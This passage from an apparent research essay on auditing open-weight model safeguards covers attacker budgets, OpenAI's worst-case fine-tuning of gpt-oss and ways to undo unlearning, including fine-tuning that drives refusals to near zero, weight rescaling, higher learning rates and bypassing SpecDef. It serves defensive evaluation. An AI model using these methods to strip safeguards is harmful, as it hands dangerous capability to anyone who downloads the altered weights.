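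AI coding agents will probably further reduce the skill an attacker needs, because they can install software, start training jobs and adjust settings after a failure. An auditor can measure this by giving an agent to someone who has never fine-tuned a model and recording whether they succeed, how long they take and how often they need expert help.

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need even these tools, because they can download one that somebody else has altered.

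If finding and carrying out an attack costs F, n people use the result and each spends r on downloading and running it, the average cost per person is

F / n + r.

Suppose an attacker spends $200,000 on data and $9,400 on a search, then shares the model with 1,000 people. That comes to about $209 per user, but the users usually pay only r because the attacker has already paid the rest. A high F therefore protects the public only if nobody who can afford it is willing to share the result. A high cost per user would protect more people, but a safeguard in the weights can't impose one after somebody has published an altered copy.

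Cryptographers have a similar problem with precomputation, which is work an attacker does once and reuses against many targets. In *Non-uniform Cracks in the Concrete* (2013), Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange showed that common security definitions can leave this work out. The best attack on P-256, a widely used encryption standard, takes about 2^128 steps without precomputation. After about 2^170 steps of precomputation, an attacker could break each key in about 2^85 steps. The usual definition counts the size of the finished attack program but not the work needed to create it, so P-256 looks weaker than it is.

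Bernstein and Lange don't consider this a practical threat, because the preparation would take far more computation than the ordinary attack. For open-weight models, the preparation can take an attacker little effort, because an altered model is like a precomputed table that somebody has already built and put online.

A model developer gives everyone the same weights, so one set of attack settings works on every copy. Website operators protect passwords from precomputed tables by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so an attacker has to start again for every password. Giving each person slightly different weights might similarly disrupt shared attack settings, but it wouldn't stop anyone from sharing a model they had already altered.

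### Which costs to count

| Cost | Who pays it | How to treat it in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the attack and writing the software | The first attacker to use the method on any model | Count only what isn't already public |
| Collecting training data | The first attacker interested in a particular harm | Count only what existing data and harmless substitutes can't replace |
| Searching for settings | The first attacker on each released model | Include every run, including failures |
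| Running the final attack | The first attacker, and others only if nobody shares the result | Include in the first attacker's compute |
| Downloading and using the altered model | Every user | Report separately, with the cost of generating and checking answers |

An audit should date its list of public tools and data, because each new release can lower the first attacker's cost.

A budget that covers only the final attack run would understate what it takes to defeat a new safeguard for the first time. But auditors shouldn't include the cost of work that is already public. If a model is protected only by refusal training, an attacker who uses public software and known settings may have almost no expenses except processor time. If the developer filtered the model's training data, collecting the missing data may be most of the cost.

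The auditor also has to separate their own search from the attacker's. An expert who knows the safeguard may succeed on the third configuration, while an outsider might need 50. To estimate how many an outsider would need, the auditor can run a random search and plot the best result against the number of configurations tried. If two of 40 random configurations defeat the safeguard, someone who tries five of them has a 24% chance of finding one that works, and someone who tries 20 has a 76% chance. This calculation doesn't work for a program like the one in *TamperBench*, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, so the auditor has to repeat the whole search several times and record how many trials each run takes.

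Picking the best of many runs also selects partly for luck, so a score reported on the same questions used to choose the configuration will tend to be slightly too high. Deeb and Roger chose their best learning rate and training time using the facts in V, although differences of a few points wouldn't change their conclusion. An auditor with enough questions should choose the configuration on one set, rerun it with several random seeds, and report the results on another set.

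## How strong an attacker to assume

An auditor who can measure attempts, compute, data and skill still has to decide how much of each to allow. The auditor can imitate the people most likely to attack, assume the strongest attacker who has the resources to try, or raise the budget until the safeguard fails and report that budget.

### Imitating likely attackers

An auditor of an open-weight model can start from records of what terrorists and criminals have spent, much as threat-led tests of banks start from intelligence about real criminals. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013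 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's money, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. In American data on terrorist attacks, planning took ten days or less in one case in five, and under three years in 98% of cases.

AI developers are usually much vaguer about the attackers they assume. Zhang collected the attacker descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies. The coding company Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Meta refers to "low and moderate skill actors", but a tester can't tell from a label like that whether to allow five attempts at a task or a hundred. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions.

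Even a precise description of the attacker can mislead an auditor of an open-weight model, because the person who does the harm may not be the person who defeats the safeguard. One of Zhang's example attackers is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, with less than $1,000 and little AI experience. An audit that imitated this person would probably find that the safeguard held. But a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), the company behind GLM-5.3.

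The relevant attacker is whoever first undoes the safeguard and is willing to share the altered weights. For refusal training, that could be a hobbyist who dislikes refusals and means no harm. Fewer hobbyists have a reason to restore virology knowledge that a model lacks, so the likely first attacker depends on the safeguard as well as the harm.

An audit that imitates likely attackers also goes wrong when it assumes they will use a particular technique. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) examines defences that developers train against a simulated attack. Such a defence can stop the simulated attacker from teaching an image generator Van Gogh's style, but a real attacker can choose other paintings, change the training settings or modify the weights before fine-tuning. Evidence about likely attackers can help the auditor set the money, time and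 skill in a budget, but the auditor should leave the choice of method open.

### Assuming the strongest attacker who can afford it

In the 1990s, when US export rules limited many products to 40-bit keys, cryptographers also had to decide how strong an attacker to assume. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie and colleagues listed possible attackers by budget and calculated how quickly each could find a key by trying every possibility.

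| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hacker | Scavenged computer time | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Individual hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 18 months | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

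The last three times assume custom-built chips. The intelligence agency has 750,000 times the money of the $400 hacker, but keeping it out takes a key only 25 bits longer. Since longer keys are very little burden to honest users, Blaze and colleagues could recommend planning for the agency. They set a minimum of 75 bits, or 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

A model developer can't buy protection on those terms, so if an audit assumes the richest attacker, that attacker will often succeed. The table below shows how quickly this happens as budgets grow. It uses the five levels of attacker that RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines for theft of a company's private weights. The last column converts each level's budget into runs of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, at $234 each.

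| RAND's level | People | Time | Budget | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 | 4 |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | 43 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million | 4,300 |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | 43,000 |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | 4.3 million |

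RAND's attackers have to spend their budgets on stealing the weights, but with an open-weight model even RAND's amateur already has them and can spend the whole budget on altering them. An attacker at RAND's third level could retrain the *Deep Ignorance* model from scratch about 20 times, so no safeguard in its weights could matter to that attacker.

The strongest attack someone could afford is more useful as a limit on testing than as a standard the safeguard must meet. For a small model, testing can stop when an attack would cost as much as retraining the model or finding a substitute. Few people could afford to retrain a very large model, so the limit there is the attacker's budget.

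### Raising the budget until the safeguard fails

An auditor who reports the budget needed to defeat a safeguard doesn't have to guess who will attack. Each reader can compare that budget with what the attackers they worry about have. A hospital worried about employees and a government worried about foreign laboratories can use the same result.

This approach also suits safeguards that only slow an attacker down. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a defence called BECON and tests it against attackers with full control of fine-tuning. The defence slowed harmful training, but the model became more harmful when attackers used a high learning rate or trained for 20 passes through the data. A verdict of "resistant" or "not resistant" would depend on where the testers stopped. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) makes a related point about six defences: the developer fixes the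 defence at release, and the attacker then chooses how long to train.

Where an audit stops can influence a developer's decision to release a model's weights. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that developers sometimes cite data filtering to justify a release. The institute found filtering effective in protein models but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

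A measured price is only an upper limit on the real one, because another team may find a cheaper attack the next week. A developer also can't tell from the price alone whether a safeguard that takes $10,000 to break is strong enough. An audit should therefore combine the three approaches. The auditor should test up to the budget of the strongest attacker the audit can afford to simulate, record results at a few budgets that likely attackers would have, and report the lowest price at which the safeguard failed.

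### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed test by a developer. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a compute budget of up to seven figures in dollars. It also assumes that the attacker can't train an equivalent model from scratch, which keeps the budget below the cost of doing so. The main attack method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the better attempts. It ran on the same system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

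One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model did no worse on tests of general ability, such as graduate-level science questions. The rest of the training was meant to add capability.

For biology, the model learned to search the web while it reasoned. The training data combined public question sets, OpenAI's internal datasets and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling this data took more expertise than a novice has, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what a novice could achieve.

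The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%, but it fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other internal biology tests. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

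For cybersecurity, the model trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They note that so many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws but would deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network.

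They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, and OpenAI published the weights.

The study assumes a much stronger attacker than most academic tests of tampering, but it gives too little detail to reproduce the budget. "Seven figures" describes what the attacker could spend, not what OpenAI spent. The paper omits the number of training steps and gives the size of the training set only for cybersecurity. The researchers also say they may have missed the model's full capability because their datasets were small, their software tools were basic, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

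That last omission may not have mattered much. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. This suggests that the filter removed little an attacker would need to restore.

### Which other developers have tested tampering

In 2025, Casper and colleagues found a reported tampering test for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss. Their review covered ten of the most downloaded language model families released that year, as well as image and video generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Some developers may have run tests without reporting them.

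At least one other developer, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, has since reported such a test. It released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published by the company, describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, and early access for four outside organisations. One of them, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists tests on versions with refusals suppressed. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

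Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced in November that customers could use and fine-tune the company's next model through its own service, and that the weights would follow a week later, once external safety testing was complete. Testing the model before releasing the weights gives outside testers some influence over the release, but a week leaves little time for a long search for attacks.

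Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in a similar way. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more people received access, and the company published the weights last. Tse and colleagues do not make clear whether the partners also fine-tuned the model. In the same framework, worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning is necessary before an open-weight release.

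### What official texts ask for

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers who sign the code agree to try to bring out a model's full capabilities (elicitation), with at least as much effort as people misusing the model could realistically manage. The code lists fine-tuning as one elicitation technique.

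Signatories also agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to distribute the model. These provisions make it hard to justify testing an open-weight model with prompts alone.

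The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) asks developers to state what each safeguard must achieve and against whom, gather evidence, and explain why it is sufficient. It also asks them to plan to reassess the safeguards after deployment. For an open-weight model, developers can use the reassessment only to warn the public and inform the next release.

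The second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommends that developers identify who might misuse a model and how, then measure the risk before deployment. It emphasizes the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

None of these texts sets a budget in dollars, training runs or attempts, so a developer could spend $500 or $500,000 on an attack and call either amount realistic. An auditor can still cite the texts to justify including fine-tuning, but has to defend the size of the budget separately.

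### Setting a budget for the model's whole life

An audit tests a model on one date, while attackers can use the same files for years. Lenstra and Verheul dealt with a similar problem in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), where they chose key lengths according to how long a secret had to last. They assumed that DES, with its 56-bit key, had been adequate in 1982. They also assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. A key that must hold until year y then needs

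56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10) bits.

For 2020 this gives 86 bits after rounding up, and for 2050 it gives 109.

An auditor can use the same reasoning for a safeguard. If B is the attacker's budget today, g is the factor by which a dollar's effective computing power grows each year, and T is how many years the safeguard must last, the test should use

B × g^T

of computing at today's prices. With g = 2 and T = 3, a $20,000 attacker calls for a $160,000 test.

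The value of g is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction a year before any change in hardware prices. But rental prices for the same processors rose in 2026, which has the opposite effect on g.

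Much of the historical gain also came from better ways to train new models. An attacker who fine-tunes an old model can't change its design or how the developer trained it, so they may benefit less from these improvements. An attacker who trains a replacement benefits fully. The cost of replacing a model may therefore fall faster than the cost of defeating its safeguard, and at some point a determined attacker will train a replacement instead.

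New attack methods can suddenly reduce the budget an attack needs, and a yearly rate of decline doesn't capture these drops. For example, a longer warm-up and more careful tuning undid much of TAR's reported resistance with no change in hardware. An auditor can allow for this by adding a safety margin, such as requiring the safeguard to withstand ten times the expected budget. The audit should state that the size of this margin is a judgement.

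The period T only needs to last until attackers can get an equally useful model without the safeguard, even if people keep the files for longer. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. At that pace, this may take only a year or two. But an auditor who chooses a short period should name the models expected to overtake this one, because if none arrives, the safeguard has to last longer than the test assumed.

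### Does every open model fail?

Critics of worst-case budgets can object that the result is known in advance, because someone with enough money and data can defeat any safeguard in a downloaded model. A strict enough test would therefore block every open-weight release, including useful and fairly harmless ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that the weakness isn't unique to open weights, since researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from closed models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. It argues that restricting open weights removes one way to get a model without safeguards but doesn't fix the underlying problem.

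The comparison with closed models is only partly convincing. A developer that publishes weights keeps no control over tuned versions of the model, whereas a provider that offers fine-tuning keeps some, even though its checks miss many attacks.

The objection is right that defeating a safeguard doesn't by itself show that a release is dangerous. The usual reply is to measure added risk, also called marginal risk, which is how much the release improves on what attackers already have. If h(M′) is the harmful capability of the altered model and h(S) is that of the best substitute, the added capability is

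max(0, h(M′) − h(S)).

How much a released model adds to what attackers can already do depends on the other models available to them, as well as on the cost of removing its safeguard. If an equally capable model has no safeguard, a model whose safeguard costs $10 to remove may add nothing, but even one that costs $100,000 to unlock may add a great deal if no other model is close to it in capability.

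Choosing a substitute to compare with the new model is difficult. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but didn't do the same to the other open-weight models they tested. This probably overstated the risk gpt-oss added, since the same fine-tuning might also have made those models more capable of harm. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. That comparison could understate the added risk, because the public couldn't use the unrestricted version. An auditor should give the substitute the same attack budget as the new model and count only models that the assumed attacker could obtain.

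Added risk as a standard has a further weakness when every developer uses it. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best available substitute on a test of harmful capability. Ten releases could each score three points higher than the last and all pass, while the capability available to attackers rose by 30 points. Both Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation. Özcan and colleagues note that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, so the least cautious developer can set the baseline for everyone.

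Low added risk compared with existing models is a good reason to publish a model, but it should be paired with a fixed limit. The auditor should report the altered model's absolute capability and compare it with both a baseline from a fixed date and the latest substitute. If the model crosses a level the developer has already called unacceptable, the availability of similar models shouldn't be enough to justify release.

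### A worked specification

The example below uses an invented open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens and then used unlearning to remove hazardous virology knowledge. All the figures are illustrative and would need adjusting for a real model.

At the November 2026 prices used earlier, training an equivalent model would cost about $1.3 million, which is the upper limit for the attacker's budget. A full attack run as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance* (305 million tokens) would cost about $240. A short trial run a tenth as long costs $24, and a long run ten times as long costs $2,400.

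| | Casual user | Skilled team | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full control of the weights; published attack tools | The same, plus the published description of the unlearning method | The same as the skilled team |
| Skill | One person with an AI coding agent and no fine-tuning experience | Two people experienced in fine-tuning and one virology graduate | Ten specialists in machine learning and virology |
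| Time | One week | Three months | Six months |
| Compute budget | $500 | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Short trial runs | 5 | 200 | 500 |
| Full runs | 1 | 40 | 150 |
| Long runs | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Total cost of runs | $360 | $19,200 | $288,000 |
| Data | Existing public datasets and harmless related text | About 25,000 public biology papers, with $5,000 for sorting them | A larger collection, with $200,000 for specialists to prepare and check it |
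| Attempts per open question | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers the attacker may put forward | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The attacker spends the money left after training on generating answers. The attacker may use any method, including prompts, refusal-direction removal and rescaling the weights, and every failed run counts towards the total. The casual user may also try any altered copy already published, so this column is worth retesting after release.

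The success criterion is the same for all three attackers. The main test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions on virology, covering facts that the auditor has kept out of the attacker's training data. Guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 65%, and the model scores 28% after unlearning. An attack succeeds if it recovers at least 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing, which means a score of

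25 + 0.8 × (65 − 25) = 57%.

The altered model must also keep at least 90% of the released model's score on a test of general ability. The auditor uses a separate set of questions to pick the best configuration, then reruns it with new random seeds before recording a success. Another 100 open questions test whether the attacker can find a correct answer without knowing it in advance. Experts grade only the answers the attacker submits.

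The auditor starts with the casual user and moves up. Suppose the casual user's best attack reaches 41%. The skilled team completes its 200 short trials, and its 23rd full run scores 61% and passes every other check. The price so far is

200 × $24 + 23 × $240 = $10,320.

The auditor can then report that the safeguard withstood the casual user's budget but failed against a skilled team that spent about $10,300 on computing, plus data and labour. Repeating the successful run costs $240, and downloading the result costs almost nothing. The auditor no longer needs to test the well-funded group's budget to show that the safeguard can fail, though doing so would still show how capable the altered model could become.

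To measure added risk, the auditor also applies the skilled team's budget to the best available substitute. If the substitute reaches 55%, the new model adds six points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that difference is about two points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The developer must then decide whether a six-point gain for anyone who downloads the altered copy is acceptable.

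A claim that the safeguard will last two years needs to be tested with larger compute budgets. If a dollar buys twice as much effective computing each year, the three budgets will by then buy what $2,000, $80,000 and $1.2 million buy today. The skilled team's search would cost about $2,600, still more than the casual user's $500. The cost of training an equivalent model would fall from $1.3 million to about $325,000, so the well-funded group could nearly afford to train its own instead of attacking the safeguard.

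## What a passed audit shows

In the worked example, the skilled team defeated the safeguard after spending $10,320 on computing, which shows that defeating it costs no more than that. If every run had failed, the auditor would know that those particular runs don't work, but someone else might still succeed the next day for $200.

The true price of defeating a safeguard is

C* = min { cost(A) : attack A defeats the safeguard },

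where the minimum covers every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. Each success puts an upper limit on C*. A failure rules out one attack and puts no lower limit on the cost of the others.

### HAWK and two years of review

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that one researcher and the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography.

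For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to give the intended security. The designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry would allow an attack, but they hadn't settled whether anyone could find one. Even in the successful search, one AI agent rejected the idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work.

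A long record of failed attacks is still evidence of security. Anthropic spent a similar amount on AES, a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001. Claude found nothing at first and concluded that there was nothing easy to find. After the researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, it made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still far from practical, and the full cipher is unaffected. Similar spending therefore did much less damage to AES, which had 25 years of scrutiny, than to HAWK, which had two. Most safeguards for open-weight models have had less scrutiny than HAWK.

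### Recovery time and what would count as a guarantee

Auditors can measure the effort a fine-tuning attack takes by its recovery time, which Rosati and colleagues count in training updates. An attack that never succeeds has an infinite recovery time. For a family of attacks F against a model M, the recovery time τ(M; F) is that of the fastest attack in F.

Suppose one attack takes 400 updates, another takes 250, and a third hasn't succeeded after 500. The family's recovery time is at most 250, and adding a fourth attack can lower it but not raise it.

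A certificate uses a measurable property of the released model to compute a proved lower limit B, where B ≤ τ(M; F) for every model the certificate covers. Rosati and colleagues prove that measuring how much information about the harmful material remains in the model can't provide a useful certificate by itself, although one might expect relearning to be slow if none remains.

A toy model that combines two of their examples shows why. The model has two parameters, a and b, and answers a·b·x when given x, which is either 1 or −1. The right answer is x, so the attacker wants a·b to equal 1. With a = 0, the model answers 0 every time, which reveals nothing about the right answer whatever the value of b. The attacker leaves b alone and trains a with learning rate η. Each update multiplies the remaining error by

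1 − ηb².

With η = 1 and b = 1, the error disappears in one update. With b = 0.1, each update removes 1% of the remaining error, so removing 90% of it takes 230 updates. The two versions give identical answers and contain the same information, so a certificate based on information alone can't guarantee more than one update for either. The slow version isn't safe either, because an attacker who raises the learning rate to 100 will remove the error in one update.

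Rosati and colleagues found the same effect in a small language model with an added output layer. They prepared 14 versions that differed only in an internal scale and gave identical outputs. The typical run recovered the removed ability in one update at full scale and in 306 updates at a fiftieth of that scale. At a hundredth, none of five runs succeeded within 500 updates. Changing the scale is mathematically equivalent to changing the learning rate, so an attacker who raised the learning rate 10,000-fold would have recovered the ability from that last version as quickly as at full scale. Without raising the learning rate, an auditor could have reported that the version survived every attack.

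They also unlearned two news categories from a small model, BERT-Tiny. In a test with one random seed, it relearned them in 280 updates, or 25 after rescaling. In separate runs with three seeds, the unlearned model took 252 updates on average, while a model that had never trained on the news data took 75. This comparison is imperfect because the model without news training was also much worse at the categories the unlearned model had kept. It does suggest that an unlearned model can relearn more slowly than one that never had the knowledge, so slow recovery is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

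### The challenge to *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. Within 293 updates, it matched the unfiltered model on the training questions but still scored six points lower on the held-out questions.

The paper's introduction calls the original resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the scale of the weights. The paper later limits this conclusion to "these runs and budget" and says that it concerns certification, not whether filtering is useful.

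The narrower version fits the evidence better. The researchers rescaled the filtered model to speed up its training, but not the unfiltered one. If the family of attacks includes rescaling, both models should be tested at the scale that suits the attacker best, and the unfiltered model might then have trained faster again. By one measure, the gap was also small before rescaling. The two models typically reached 60% on the training questions only 25 updates apart, and the researchers checked only every 25 updates.

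This attack was much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and it trained the model on 1,172 multiple-choice questions, each shown once, instead of passages from biology papers. The held-out test had only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about five points.

The experiment still weakens the original argument. If a filtered model recovers slowly in one test, an auditor can't assume that missing knowledge is the reason. A fairer test would give both models the same choice of scales and run the full-length attack on each. Five scales and three seeds per model would take 30 runs, or about $7,000 at the earlier price of $234 each. *DETER*, published a month after the paper reporting this experiment, still cites *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering is substantially more durable than unlearning after training.

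Earlier in the year, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a much simpler choice, the learning rate, can also change the result. They retrained protected models at several learning rates and counted the updates needed to score above 60% on WMDP-Bio, stopping at 510 updates.

| Model | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
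|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unprotected | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | More than 510 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | More than 510 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, stricter filter | No result | More than 510 | 126 |

An auditor who used only the lowest learning rate would have passed RMU and TAR, and one who used only the middle rate would have passed the filtered model. All of them failed at the highest rate. The filtered model lasted longest, but it started from a different base model, so how long it lasted isn't directly comparable with the others.

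### A guarantee against ordinary fine-tuning

The same paper presents SpecDef, which comes closer to a guarantee against fine-tuning. SpecDef greatly enlarges certain values in a few layers, which makes ordinary training unstable. It also adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. Under the paper's mathematical assumptions, this provably slows standard training methods. In one test with a strong setting, every fine-tuning run, across five learning rates, wrecked the model within about ten updates.

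The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the defence. Rosati and colleagues point out that such an attacker could merge the added layers back into the model. They also prove a more general limit on defences of this type. If the defence raises the largest of these values to M, an attacker who makes the model k times larger can reduce it to

M^(1/k).

If M is 10,000, using a model four times larger reduces it to 10. The attacker pays for the larger model and can train normally again.

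SpecDef could therefore help prevent accidental safeguard loss, as when the law firm fine-tunes a model on contracts. But it slows all training, so the firm would also lose the ability to adapt the model.

### A statistical bound for erased image concepts

The certificate that Mansi and colleagues propose for image generators covers an attacker who changes the input. A text encoder turns a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method shifts the embedding along a direction associated with the erased concept, and one classifier checks that the shifted embedding still represents it. The generator then makes an image, and a second classifier checks whether the concept appears. With 99% confidence,

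P(concept appears) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + e₁ + e₂ + s,

where p₁ is the share of shifts that the first classifier rejects, p₂ is the share of images in which the second finds the concept, e₁ and e₂ are the classifiers' error rates, and s allows for sampling error.

For violent images from an unedited model, the bound is

26.8% + 15.8% + 13.4% + 13.7% + 4% = 73.7%.

Only 15.8 points come from images in which the classifier detected violence. Most of the rest comes from rejected shifts and classifier errors, so a high bound may reflect the measuring tools more than the generator.

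Across six erasure methods, two generators and three kinds of concept, the bound exceeded measured attack success by 16.2% on average. It was higher than the success rate of every attack tried in 32 of 36 cases. In the other four, an attack's success rate exceeded the bound, which was supposed to be an upper limit. For artistic styles erased with the MACE method, for example, the bound was 42.7% and one attack succeeded 50.2% of the time.

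This is consistent with the mathematics, because the bound describes shifts drawn at random from a chosen distribution along one direction. An attacker looks for the worst input and can search in other directions. Mansi and colleagues say the successful prompts were barely coherent and may lie outside the direction their method explores.

The calculation also assumes independent samples, but its 138,156 embeddings come from about 600 prompts per concept. If only the prompts count as independent, the sampling allowance for p₁ alone grows from 0.5 to about 7.6 percentage points. The certificate also assumes that the generator's weights are fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who fine-tunes the generator to restore the concept.

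### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning promises that an unlearned model will be nearly indistinguishable from one made without the deleted data. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use the standard definition. Let U be the unlearned model and R the reference model made without the data, both of which vary with the randomness in training. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

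Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a stronger promise.

The guarantee still holds after an attacker fine-tunes the model, but it only compares R and U. If a fine-tuning attack succeeds on R with probability p, it succeeds on U with probability at most e^ε·p + δ. For example, if the attack teaches R the forbidden material 85% of the time, the limit for U is 94% when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. The certificate shows that the deleted data gives the attacker little extra help, but it doesn't stop the attacker from regaining the ability with other data. In the earlier security game, it would limit the attacker's advantage but not their win rate.

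To test these promises, Sarmasarkar and colleagues train a model on some batches of data but not others, make it unlearn the batches it saw, and have an auditor guess which those were. If the auditor does much better than chance, ε must be above some level. The test can therefore disprove a claimed ε but can't prove one. It also doesn't include retraining the model to regain an ability.

On a small image classifier, one method based on second derivatives had an ε of at least 142.5, which makes its guarantee meaningless. Its proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Two methods whose proofs apply to neural networks passed the audit.

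### Could the audit have found a failure?

In one of those passes, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested model clipping with a claimed ε of up to 100,000, a guarantee so weak that it rules out almost nothing. The audit still gave a lower limit of about zero. Either the method removes the data's influence much more thoroughly than its proof guarantees, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains. The result doesn't show which, and this is a problem with audits in general. The researchers also tried a simpler auditing method that could not have failed anything, because with only ten runs its lower limit would have been zero even if every guess had been right.

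Before trusting a pass, an auditor should run the same attack, with the same budget, on a model known to be breakable. This could be a model with an older unlearning method, or one in which the auditor has hidden some facts, as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the new safeguard is very weak evidence that the safeguard works. If it succeeds in 30 of 40 runs on the old safeguard and none of 40 on the new one, the new safeguard has at least stopped an attack that works on the old one.

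### Reporting runs that didn't succeed

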